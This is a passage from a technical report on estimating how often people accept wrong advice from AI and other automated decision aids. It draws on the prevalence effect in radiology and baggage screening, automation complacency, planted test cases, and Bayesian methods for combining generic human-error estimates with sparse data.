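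Some advice in the cockpit can be wrong. The working group describes a 2005 runway overrun at Chicago Midway in which the pilots weren't fully aware of the assumptions behind a laptop's landing-distance calculation. One airline told the group about a flight management system that accepted a common type of descent instruction and appeared at a glance to have handled it correctly, but gave erroneous guidance. An analyst could estimate *a* from cases like these if somebody recorded every instance of wrong guidance, including those the crew noticed.

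The working group found that the systems were so dependable that failing to cross-check properly rarely led to trouble, and that crews saw little benefit in checking. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and set out to train its pilots to be more suspicious. The effect of reliability on checking may well carry over to AI decision support, since a radiologist whose software is right 99 times in 100 has much the same reason to stop checking, but the size of the effect will not carry over.

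An audit of AI advice would have to be large, since 400 consultations with one recommendation each would include only about 20 wrong ones at *q* = 0.05. Observers could concentrate on departments where the software is known to do badly, as airlines send them to troublesome airports, but *a* may be different there. Observers would also often be unable to tell during the consultation which recommendations were wrong. A cockpit observer can check the altitude on the display against the clearance, but a missed tumour may not be discovered for months.

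## Estimating error rates for rare and dangerous advice failures

Most wrong recommendations that an audit finds will probably be minor. Mistakes that could kill a patient or damage a plant are much rarer, but they matter most in a risk model. Suppose an AI gives dangerously wrong advice once in 10,000 decisions. A million decisions then contain about 100 such cases, and an analyst can use only those to estimate *a*, the wrong-advice error rate, for dangerous failures.

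### How many decisions it takes

Suppose people catch the AI's mistake in all *n* of the dangerous cases on record. If the true error rate is *a*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *a* that makes this chance 5%, which works out to about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that *a* is below 1%, an analyst therefore needs about 300 dangerous failures without a single human error, or 3 million decisions. Each error that does occur raises the requirement:

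| Human errors observed | Dangerous failures needed to show *a* < 1% | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 475 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 630 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 775 | 7.8 million |

Even a team with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the zero-error version of this test, which requires getting through 300 cases without an error.

Showing that *a* is high takes far less data. With 30 errors in 100 cases, the 95% interval is about 0.21 to 0.40. In most of the clinical experiments, *a* was between 0.2 and 0.7, so a million decisions, containing about 100 failures, may well be enough to show that the human check is weak. Showing that people nearly always catch dangerous advice takes several million. In either case, someone first has to find the failures among the decisions.

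These figures also assume that the cases are independent, but errors often cluster by person or hospital. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. For 300 cases without an error, and with invented but plausible correlations, it gives roughly:

| Grouping of the 300 cases | ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on *a* |
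|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people, 1 case each | – | 300 | 1% |
| 30 people, 10 cases each | 0.10 | 158 | 2% |
| 5 hospitals, 60 cases each | 0.05 | 76 | 4% |
| 2 software versions, 150 cases each | 0.05 | 36 | 8% |

The analyst has to get ρ from somewhere else, because data without any errors can't show whether errors cluster.

Software versions are the hardest grouping to deal with. A hospital that makes 100,000 decisions a year would need 30 years to reach 3 million decisions, and the vendor will have replaced the software many times by then. Pooling data from 30 such hospitals shortens this to one year. But a single fault in the current version might cause most of that year's dangerous failures, and 300 responses to the same mistake are weak evidence of how people would respond to a different one.

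### People miss more of what they rarely see

Researchers can avoid waiting for rare failures by making them common, for example by planting errors in laboratory experiments. But people behave differently when failures are common.

The best-studied example is visual search. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase is called the prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report one.

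Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of cases. Each mammogram went to one radiologist. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

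The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patient is real. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out interruptions or a heavy workload. The clinic figure rests on only 50 readings, so its 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The images also carried marks from older detection software, and Evans and colleagues did not separate the cancers the software had marked from those it had missed, so the 30% is a mixture of *a* and *b*.

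One of several objections to the prevalence effect is that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row simply press the wrong key. When researchers let participants correct their last answer, the effect disappeared in some experiments. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, explain that allowing corrections removes the effect in easy searches but not in difficult ones, which are a better model for reading a mammogram.

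Another objection comes from David Gur's laboratory studies in radiology, in which the frequency of disease did not change the AUC. But the AUC measures how well readers rank cases, not how willing they are to call one positive. A later analysis of the same data found a shift in readers' confidence that is consistent with greater reluctance to call a case positive when disease is rare. Since *a* depends on the final decision, an analyst should expect it to change even when the AUC doesn't.

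Professionals may be somewhat less affected than lay people. For the same change in target frequency, the miss rate rose about fourfold in Wolfe's baggage task and two and a half times among the radiologists. But both groups missed 30% of the rare targets, on very different images, so this is weak evidence of a professional advantage. Motivation and attention also seem to matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public with targets on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, a short experiment with alert volunteers will underestimate the error rate at the end of a long shift.

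Adding a second person reduces misses less than it would if the two people's errors were independent. If two independent readers each miss 30% of targets, both should miss only 9%. But Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling many people's answers usually reduced misses. However, when targets appeared in 10% of cases and individuals missed more than half of them, pooling raised the miss rate because the majority was usually wrong.

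### Rare targets that the software also misses

For an omission error, the rare event is a target that the software fails to flag. If 0.5% of women have cancer and the software misses 10% of cancers, a radiologist will encounter an unflagged cancer once in 2,000 cases.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested detection software in an artificial task modelled on breast screening. People were more likely to miss targets that the software had left unmarked, and this effect was larger when targets were rare. An interactive version of the software did not have the same effect, so the size of the effect depends on the design of the aid.

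Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced marks on the image with a short message beside it. In four experiments, 152 students each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained an added cancer. The software failed to flag 10 of the 30. Overall, students missed more of the unflagged cancers than the flagged ones, and the gap was larger when the software showed a message with every image, so that an unflagged cancer came with a label such as "Cancer Absent". In one experiment, however, students missed more of the flagged cancers, and Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for this. They had asked students to confirm every answer, so accidental key presses are unlikely to have caused either result.

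None of the four experiments had a condition without the software, so they don't give *u*, the unaided error rate. They also differed greatly from the clinic, even at "low prevalence." An unflagged cancer appeared once in 30 images instead of once in 2,000, and the software was wrong on a third of all images.

### Automation that almost never fails

Reliability can reduce checking in tasks other than visual search. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The share of malfunctions that the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After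 about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied.

This experiment found a difference between constant and changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose automation was always poor. It therefore doesn't show how *a* varies with *q*, the advice failure rate, although researchers often cite it as evidence that people stop checking reliable automation. The effect also disappeared when watching for malfunctions was the only task. A radiologist who only reads scans may be closer to that condition than a nurse looking after six patients.

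*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, found complacency among experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. *Understanding Is Key*, a field study of rail signallers who used real automation, only partly confirmed the laboratory findings on trust. The signallers' understanding of the system mattered more than its reliability. Professionals who know why their software fails might keep checking it where it is likely to fail. But the signallers' trust doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

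Like Skogstad and colleagues, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua expects people to check less as AI gets better, which he calls "falling asleep at the wheel", according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Laboratory automation has to fail several times an hour to produce any data, but *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

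For such systems, the first failure a person meets may be the only one in their career. In one of the driving experiments described earlier, every trial had a failure, and drivers left the road in 0.25% of trials. In another, 28% of drivers crashed when they met a single conflict after half an hour without trouble. The tasks were very different, so the hundredfold gap doesn't measure the effect of meeting a failure for the first time. But Mole and colleagues, who ran the first experiment, acknowledge that repeating a few kinds of failure can give people practice at handling them.

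Measuring only first failures takes a lot of participants' time. To show that *a* is below 1%, researchers would need 300 people, each with a long history of receiving good advice. If each person made one decision a minute and met the failure after 10,000 decisions, the experiment would take about 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 working years.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have the same problem as hospitals, since real bombs almost never appear in carry-on bags. Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

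In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of TIP records from a European airport. The system projected threat images onto 2.9% of bags and recorded about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners, which implies that they inspected roughly 41 million bags. Real bombs are too rare to have produced even a thousandth as much data.

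A large total number of projected threats doesn't guarantee a reliable score for each screener, because some threats are much harder to see than others. In the first half-year, each screener needed 93 projected threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, each needed 189. The average hit rate had risen over the four years, so most screeners were close to the maximum and their scores differed less. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the stored images.

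Covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, provide a check on the TIP scores. In the 1,184 covert tests, each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score raised the odds of finding the item by a factor of about 1.5. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the projected ones. Analysts can therefore use TIP scores to compare screeners and track changes in performance, but an error rate taken directly from the scores would be too low.

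Part of the gap may come from images that look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images could undermine the method. An airport could use its covert tests to correct the TIP error rate, but it shouldn't use another airport's correction. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 21% here.

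The machines in Buser and colleagues' data had no automated explosive detection, so the error rate is a version of *u*. To measure *a* at an airport with detection software, the operator would have to project a threat and suppress the software's alarm.

Projected threats also make screeners better at finding threats, which is one reason airports use them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained the letter, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the original 250. In a later experiment with two different targets, detection improved mainly for the target that appeared more often in the added trials. Becker and colleagues conclude that the added trials work by making people think targets are more common.

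An airport that projects threats every day doesn't need to remove this effect from its estimate, because its screeners work under those conditions. The estimate becomes too low if the airport stops projecting threats, or if a real attacker brings an item that doesn't look like the stored images.

### Planting cases in clinics and industrial plants

Evans and colleagues suggest turning their method into a routine audit. Planting cancers raised their frequency from about 0.3% to 1%, which implies that the practice read roughly 7,000 mammograms during the study. If the software failed dangerously once in 10,000 cases, the practice would expect fewer than one natural failure in that time, compared with the 50 cancers the researchers planted. At the same pace, six such practices could collect 300 planted cases in nine months.

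The hospital would have to leave the AI's mark off each planted cancer, or attach wrong advice to an invented patient. The readings would then give *a* under real working conditions, if staff couldn't tell the planted cases from real ones. Evans and colleagues had to create false names, birth dates and record numbers, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing a planted case.

An invented patient can't receive the wrong treatment, but invented cases take up time that radiologists could have spent on real ones. Someone also has to stop each case before it has consequences, such as a phone call to a nonexistent woman. Evans and colleagues did this by telling radiologists that the case was invented as soon as they tried to file an abnormal report. With a planted wrong dose, the danger would come when the doctor accepted the advice, so the system would have to block the order every time.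 Attaching wrong advice to a real patient would be much harder to justify, because the patient's safety would depend entirely on that block.

The staff also need to consent. All 14 radiologists agreed to take part, though they didn't know which cases were planted. Chen and Howe assume that a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists about such a scheme, so they told their participants they had added targets to make them more common. Participants still changed their behaviour. In a version with simulated tumours, they found more tumours but also raised more false alarms. Telling people about planted cases therefore doesn't stop those cases from affecting the measurement.

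A hospital can limit the distortion by planting cases rarely and far apart. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen trials, so a reader who sees a planted case hundreds of cases after the previous one should be in a nearly normal state of mind.

This method is poorly suited to control rooms because there is no equivalent of an invented patient. If the software displays a false diagnosis of the real plant, operators may act on it, or may respond slowly to a real fault that occurs at the same time. A simulator is the obvious alternative, although operators will know they are in one.

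### Near misses and precursors

Hospitals and plants can also learn from dangerous advice that did no harm. An analyst needs both kinds of near miss. In one, the person rejects the bad advice, which is a success. In the other, the person accepts it and somebody else catches the mistake, but the acceptance still counts toward *a*.

Suppose doctors report rejecting 70 dangerous doses, and pharmacists stop another 24 that doctors had signed (the numbers are invented). If pharmacists catch 80% of such doses, doctors must have signed about 30, so *a* is 30/100, or 0.30. If pharmacists catch only half, doctors signed 48, and *a* is 48/118, or 0.41. The estimate depends on the pharmacists' detection rate, which is hard to know if pharmacists tend to miss the same doses as doctors. The estimate also assumes that doctors report every dose they reject, and they are probably no more likely than pilots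 to report a problem they fixed in seconds.

Precursors are events that make an accident more likely and happen much more often than accidents. For AI advice, the most useful precursor may be accepting a recommendation without looking at the evidence. Software can record this for every decision, including those where the advice is right, so a million decisions provide a million observations instead of 100. If doctors accept 35% of recommendations without opening the chart, and miss 10% of the errors when they do open it, *a* is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.42.

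The calculation assumes that people don't check more often when the advice is wrong, and that they can't spot the error without checking. Both assumptions are reasonable when a wrong diagnosis is plausible, but they fail when it is absurd. In the simulated intensive care ward, physicians rejected most of the extreme doses without looking at the chart any more than usual, so this method would have greatly overestimated *a*.

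Minor errors are a weak basis for estimating how often people miss dangerous ones, because people may not catch both at the same rate. A hospital will see many doses that are 20% too high before it sees one that is ten times too high, but people probably catch the larger error more often. A dangerous error that looks ordinary, such as the right dose of the wrong drug, may be no easier to catch than a minor one.

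### When the AI fails on cases that people also find hard

Planted errors may also be too easy to catch, because the cases an AI really gets wrong tend to be harder for people too, as in the dermatology experiment and the study of head scans.

If an AI's rare failures are concentrated in hard cases, a study that attaches wrong advice to randomly chosen cases can greatly underestimate *a*, the rate at which people err when given wrong advice. As an invented example, suppose 1% of cases are very hard, and 90% of the AI's dangerous failures occur in them. Suppose also that people given wrong advice err on 60% of the very hard cases and 5% of the others. For the AI's real failures, *a* is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.55. If researchers attach wrong advice to 300 randomly chosen cases, only about three will be very hard, so the researchers should expect to measure an *a* of about 0.06.

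People may also depend on the software most when the case is hard. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid improved accuracy on difficult tasks but made no detectable difference on easy ones. If people have learned to rely on the software for hard cases, they will be least able to decide alone when it fails on one.

The remedy is to test people mostly on hard cases and then weight the results. Researchers could estimate the error rate separately for hard and ordinary cases, with 150 of each, and combine the two using their shares among real failures. This would give far more information about hard cases than a random sample, but the researchers have to know the shares. If 90 of 100 known failures are hard cases, the uncertainty in that share alone puts *a* between about 0.50 and 0.57. With only 10 known failures, 9 of them hard, the range is about 0.36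 to 0.60. The method also can't account for kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

If a hospital has an archive of cases with established answers, it can run the AI on 3 million of them, find about 300 dangerous failures, and show people only those failures, mixed with ordinary cases. The search takes mostly computing time. Instead of 3 million decisions, people would make 3,000 if one case in 10 were a failure, or 30,000 if one in 100 were. Even at one in 100, failures would be a hundred times more common than in practice, so the prevalence effect would again distort the measured error rate.

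### Extrapolating from more frequent failures

Researchers can try to correct for this by measuring errors at several failure frequencies and extending the curve to rarer failures. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, drew such a curve from millions of trials of a phone game called Airport Scanner. Detection rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a target's frequency, and the line accounted for 92% of the variation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

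The choice of curve matters a great deal outside the range of the data. Wolfe and colleagues' two results, 7% missed when half the images had a target and 30% missed when 1% did, fit all three of these curves:

| Assumed shape | Missed at 1 in 1,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off below 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Misses rise in a straight line against log frequency | 44% | 57% |
| Log-odds of a miss rise in a straight line against log frequency | 54% | 77% |

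The game data are evidence against levelling off and suggest an even steeper rise than the other two curves. But each item in the game had its own frequency, so the rare ones may also have been harder to see, or players may never have learned what they looked like. Wolfe and colleagues changed how often the targets appeared, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect.

It is also unclear whether the horizontal axis should show failures per decision or failures per unit of time. A doctor who makes 20 decisions a day will encounter a 1-in-10,000 failure about once every 500 working days, while a screener who makes 2,000 will encounter one about every 5 working days. The failure rate per decision is the same, but the screener is much more likely to remember the last failure.

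For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, the 30% to 77% in the last column is more useful as a starting range than as an estimate of *a*. The curves describe unaided search for rare targets, so an analyst has to assume that people respond to rare AI failures in a similar way. A few dozen well-checked failures from the workplace being studied could narrow that range considerably.

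## Bayesian updating of generic error estimates with sparse data

An analyst who has only a few dozen well-checked cases of wrong advice can use Bayesian updating to combine them with a generic estimate from a handbook or database. This is the standard method, and nuclear analysts have long used it to estimate failure rates for pumps and valves. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide how much weight to give the generic estimate and whether it describes the right kind of error.

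### The beta-binomial update

The analyst first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the error rate before the new data. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β). It acts like earlier experience of α errors in α + β trials, though neither number has to be whole. If people then make x errors in n new trials, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(α + x, β + n − x), and its mean is

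(α + x) / (α + β + n)

The update therefore just adds the new errors to the old errors and the new trials to the old trials.

An analyst with no earlier information often uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which counts as half an error in one trial. Park and colleagues got their estimate of 0.038 this way: the Korean reactor crews made no errors in 12 diagnoses, which gives 0.5/13. The upper end of their 90% interval is about 900 times the lower end. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is also meant to be neutral, but it gives 1/14, or 0.071, which is nearly twice as high because there are so few trials.

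### Three estimates from the same 20 trials

Suppose a hospital shows 20 physicians one wrong AI recommendation each, and 3 of them make the wrong decision (the numbers are invented). The analyst also has a generic estimate of 0.01. This is the starting value for a diagnosis in SPAR-H, a method that supports risk models for more than 70 US nuclear plants. Models of AI-assisted work use similar values. In the gas separator study, Wen took 0.004 to 0.014 from the NRC's database for errors related to the human-system interface.

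A common way to turn a single number into a prior is to set α to 0.5 and choose β to give the right mean, which here produces Beta(0.5, 49.5). The analyst might also decide that the experiment was too artificial and count each trial as only a quarter of a trial:

| Prior | Weight of the 20 trials | Calculation | Estimate of *a* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Full | 3.5/70 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
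| Jeffreys | Full | 3.5/21 | 0.167 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| Generic | One quarter | 1.25/55 | 0.023 | 0.002 to 0.06 |

The highest estimate is seven times the lowest, although every row uses the same physician data. Each estimate averages the prior mean and the observed rate of 0.15, weighted by their numbers of trials. The generic prior counts as 50 trials, and the Jeffreys prior as only one. The generic prior therefore outweighs the 20 real trials, and after the discount it does so by ten to one.

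Those 50 trials come from setting α to 0.5, not from observation. This setting makes the prior's weight equal to 0.5 divided by its mean, so a generic estimate of 0.001 would count as 500 trials, and one of 0.0001 as 5,000. Lower generic estimates therefore take more data to change, even if the same expert guessed all three values in the same session.

### A generic estimate of the wrong quantity

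The more basic problem is that the 0.01 figure and the 20 trials measure different error rates. The 0.01 estimates *u*, the unaided error rate, which is how often people misdiagnose something without advice or with instruments that work. The 20 trials measure *a*, the error rate when the advice is wrong. Averaging the two pulls the estimate of *a* toward *u*.

The formula for experiments with a first answer shows how little the generic estimate contributes. If 1% of people would be wrong before seeing the advice, then

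*a* = 0.99·*s* + 0.01·(1 − *c*)

The second term covers people who start out wrong, less the share *c* who correct themselves, and it cannot exceed 0.01. Almost all of *a* comes from *s*, the rate at which people give up a right answer, and the generic estimate contains no information about *s*.

An analyst could look for a generic value from an event closer to the one being estimated. SPAR-H has a multiplier of 50 for a missing or misleading interface, which raises its starting value for an action from 0.001 to 0.05. If the physicians' decision counts as an action, updating on the same 3 errors in 20 trials gives an estimate of 0.007 with the ordinary value as the prior and 0.117 with the misleading-interface value. The second estimate is far more believable, though the multiplier covers blank and faulty displays as well as wrong recommendations. *KRAIL* (2024) offers a newer way to get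 base values by combining the NRC's tables with language models, but faster retrieval doesn't help if the tables have no entry for the event.

A generic estimate is still a reasonable prior for *u*, and perhaps for *b*, the error rate when the advice is right. A prior built from cases of wrong advice, such as those in the five clinical experiments used below, is better for *a*.

### Updating SPAR-H with 15 simulator runs

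Groth, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, applied the beta-binomial update to real crews. SPAR-H multiplies its starting value by factors for eight conditions, such as 10 for barely adequate time and 5 for poor procedures. The crews' results came from experiments that Halden researchers ran in 2010 on a training simulator in the United States. Four crews worked through up to four scenarios each, for a total of 15 runs. Groth and colleagues rated the eight conditions for each run, calculated the SPAR-H value, turned it into a prior with α or β set to 0.5, and added the results:

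| Scenario | SPAR-H value | Weight of prior, in trials | Crews that failed | Updated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of feedwater | 0.001 | 500 | 0 of 4 | 0.00099 |
| Complex tube rupture, no time limit | 0.167 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.214 |
| Complex tube rupture, 40-minute limit | 0.167 | 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.500 |
| Loss of pump cooling and seal water | 1.00 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Basic tube rupture | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.0001 |

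The complex rupture appears twice because the risk model and the experiment defined failure differently. In the risk model, a crew fails if a relief valve opens before the crew isolates the damaged steam generator and controls its pressure. The experimenters added a 40-minute limit, which raised the result from 0.214 to 0.500, a larger change than any other step in the calculation produced. Groth and colleagues suggest a fuller analysis could treat the number of failures as uncertain too. Giving the two counts equal weight would give an estimate of about 0.36.

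In the other three scenarios, the updated values barely differ from the SPAR-H values, and Groth and colleagues conclude that the data agree with SPAR-H and add to its credibility. That conclusion seems too strong, because the priors were so heavy that almost no result could have moved them far in absolute terms. If all four crews had failed in the feedwater scenario, the estimate would have risen only to 4.5/504, or 0.009. And if the true failure rate there were 10%, a hundred times the SPAR-H value, all four crews would still succeed 66% of the time. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of prior is hard to update with sparse data when errors are rare.

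### Checking for conflict between prior and data

The posterior mean does not show whether the prior and the data disagree. Before averaging them, an analyst can calculate how unlikely the data would be if the prior were right. Under the hospital's generic prior, the probability of 3 or more errors in 20 trials is about 0.8%. Either something unusual happened or the prior is wrong, and here there is an obvious reason to suspect the prior.

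For the complex tube rupture, the SPAR-H prior gives a 40% chance that at least one of four crews fails, so one failure is weak evidence that SPAR-H is too optimistic. Three or more failures would be stronger evidence, because the prior gives them only a 7% chance. Groth and colleagues' conclusion that SPAR-H underestimated this error therefore depends mostly on the 40-minute limit.

A simpler check is to see how far the estimate moves. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) tested this in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability*, using artificial data with a known answer. With 50 observations and a prior centred on the right value, the median typically moved by 24% to 36%. When the prior was ten times too low, the median rose by 254% to 796%. In the hospital example, the estimate rises about ninefold, from 0.005 to 0.046.

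Both checks need enough trials to reveal a conflict, and neither repairs one. A mixture prior can repair a conflict because it allows for the chance that the generic estimate doesn't apply. Suppose the hospital's analyst gives the generic prior an 80% chance of being relevant and assigns the other 20% to the Jeffreys prior. The 3 observed errors are about seven times as likely under the Jeffreys prior as under the generic one, so the update raises the Jeffreys prior's share from 20% to 64%, and the estimate of *a* becomes 0.125. If the 20 trials had produced no errors, the update would have raised the generic prior's share instead.

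### Power priors and the choice of weight

Counting each older trial as a quarter of a trial is an example of a power prior. As *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) explains, the analyst raises the likelihood of the older data to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the older data have no influence, and at 1 they count in full. For error counts, a power of δ turns x errors in n trials into δx errors in δn trials.

The method suits the volunteer experiments discussed earlier, which provide evidence about professionals but shouldn't be given full weight. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers accepted wrong advice. At δ = 0.1, they count as 6 errors in 10 trials. Adding the Jeffreys prior and the data from the 20 physicians gives an estimated error rate of 9.5/31, or 0.31. At δ = 0.3 the estimate is 0.42, and without the volunteers it is 0.167.

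The result depends on which data the analyst discounts. The 0.023 in the first table came from keeping the generic prior at full weight and discounting the data from the physicians, the only people in the calculation who had seen wrong advice. Giving the physician data full weight and the generic prior a quarter of its weight yields 3.125/32.5, or 0.096.

One objection to this method is that δ, the weight given to the old data, is arbitrary. Vedros, in *System Initiating Event Frequency Estimation using Uncertain Data*, faced a similar problem with a new reactor safety system that had no directly applicable records, so the analyst had to judge how well other data applied. Alternatively, δ can be treated as unknown and estimated along with the error rate. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes a flaw in the original version of this approach, in which multiplying the likelihood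 of the old data by a constant could change the answer. Recording the same errors as a total rather than as an ordered list introduces such a constant, but it shouldn't affect the result. A normalized version of the approach removes the problem.

Even the normalized version doesn't automatically find the right weight. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that as the data grow, the estimated weight goes to zero if the two sources differ at all, but doesn't go to one if they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that approximately the same limit holds for counts of successes and failures. Shen proposes choosing the prior for δ to encourage borrowing when the sources agree and limit it when they conflict. The resulting priors often differ considerably from the uniform prior that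 people tend to use by default.

With several older sources, each can have its own weight, and *ANPP* (2024) adapts the normalized method to that case. But a sample of 20 physicians is too small to show much about how relevant three or four other data sets are. It is probably more honest for a hospital to pick a few weights, explain them, and publish the estimate under each. If the decision is the same at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the arbitrary choice between them doesn't matter.

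### Pooling sources that differ

A hierarchical model assumes that every source has its own error rate and that these rates come from a common distribution. The analyst estimates the centre and spread of that distribution as well as the individual rates. Data from the other sources strongly influence each estimate when the rates are similar, but have little influence when the rates differ widely.

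Five of the clinical experiments put *a* at 0.17, 0.30, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.66. A rough version of the calculation for the hospital goes like this:

1. Convert each rate to log-odds, the logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*). The average is −0.44, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.39, and the standard deviation is 0.86. Some of that spread is sampling error, so take 0.8 for the real differences between settings.
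2. Convert the hospital's 3 errors in 20 trials. The log-odds are ln(3/17), or −1.73, with a sampling variance of 1/3 + 1/17, or 0.39.
3. Give the hospital's own result a weight of 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.39), or 0.62, and the average of the experiments the remaining 0.38.
4. The weighted average is −1.24, which converts back to an *a* of 0.22.

This is more than four times the 0.05 that came from the generic prior. The estimate also depends on the assumed spread. A standard deviation of 0.2 would raise it to 0.36, and one of 2 would lower it to 0.17. Five experiments are too few to estimate the spread precisely, so an analyst should show the result for several values here as well.

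The same model can include simulator runs and audited hospital logs if every source reports errors among cases where the advice was wrong. Greco and colleagues later extended their work to expert judgement in *A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment* (2023), which combines that judgement with simulator data and links the result to evidence from a particular plant.

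### False precision from lumped data

The main argument for hierarchical models is that pooling the counts makes the result look too certain. In one of Greco and colleagues' tests, the true error rates for the middle 90% of crews ran from 0.025 to 0.10. After 1,000 artificial observations with 58 errors, the beta-binomial update gave an interval of 0.046 to 0.071, which estimates the average crew's error rate well but understates how much crews differ. The hierarchical model gave an interval of 0.011 to 0.138, which was too wide but covered the true range.

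Because the lumped prior has a narrow interval, it responds too little when a plant adds its own results. Greco and colleagues started from 200 of the pooled observations, then supposed that 2 of a plant's 10 crews failed. The lumped estimate rose only from 0.055 to about 0.06. The hierarchical estimate rose from 0.052 to 0.093, because its prior allowed for a plant that was worse than average.

The HuREX records show a similar contrast in real data. For 40 omissions in 830 orders to manipulate equipment, the lumped interval was 0.036 to 0.064 and the hierarchical interval was 0.008 to 0.112. The lumped interval is far too narrow to use for the next crew.

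Greco and colleagues' artificial crews each attempted the task once, so the data can't distinguish a group in which everyone errs 5% of the time from one in which 5% of people always err. The estimated spread in error rates must therefore come largely from the prior. A hospital that tested each physician only once would likewise estimate the average better than the spread. It could learn more by giving each physician several wrong recommendations, spaced months apart so that the physicians don't become wary.

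Greco and colleagues find that for error rates of a few percent, a few hundred observations are enough for a useful estimate, or about 50 if the prior is good. For rates below 0.001, the number of observations needed becomes impractical. This is encouraging for estimating *a*, which is usually much higher than 0.001, as long as researchers can plant the wrong advice rather than wait for it.

### Sources that don't belong together

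Hierarchical pooling assumes that the sources are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another before seeing the results. The five clinical experiments aren't exchangeable. The simulated ward used absurd doses, which should make *a* low, and the dermatology questions that the model got wrong were hard for everyone. Pooling the effect of wrong advice relative to *u*, instead of pooling *a* itself, removes some of the difference in difficulty. Five experiments are too few to also correct for profession, format and type of error.

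The nuclear databases have the same problem on a larger scale. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, had 26,153 results from crews in the NRC's training database, of which 209 (0.8%) were unsatisfactory. They warn against drawing conclusions from such totals because the data mix different contexts and omit others. To combine the database with other sources, they would have had to translate more than 200 variables into common terms, and they left a later project to finish that work.

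Groth and colleagues (2014) defend the use of simulator data by arguing that crews facing the same conditions will respond in the same way in a simulator and in a real plant, even if simulated accidents are harder on average. This is a fair argument if the list of conditions is complete. However, SPAR-H's eight conditions don't include whether the crew expects a fault or whether the last 500 recommendations were right, and both probably affect *a*.

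### Conservative bounds

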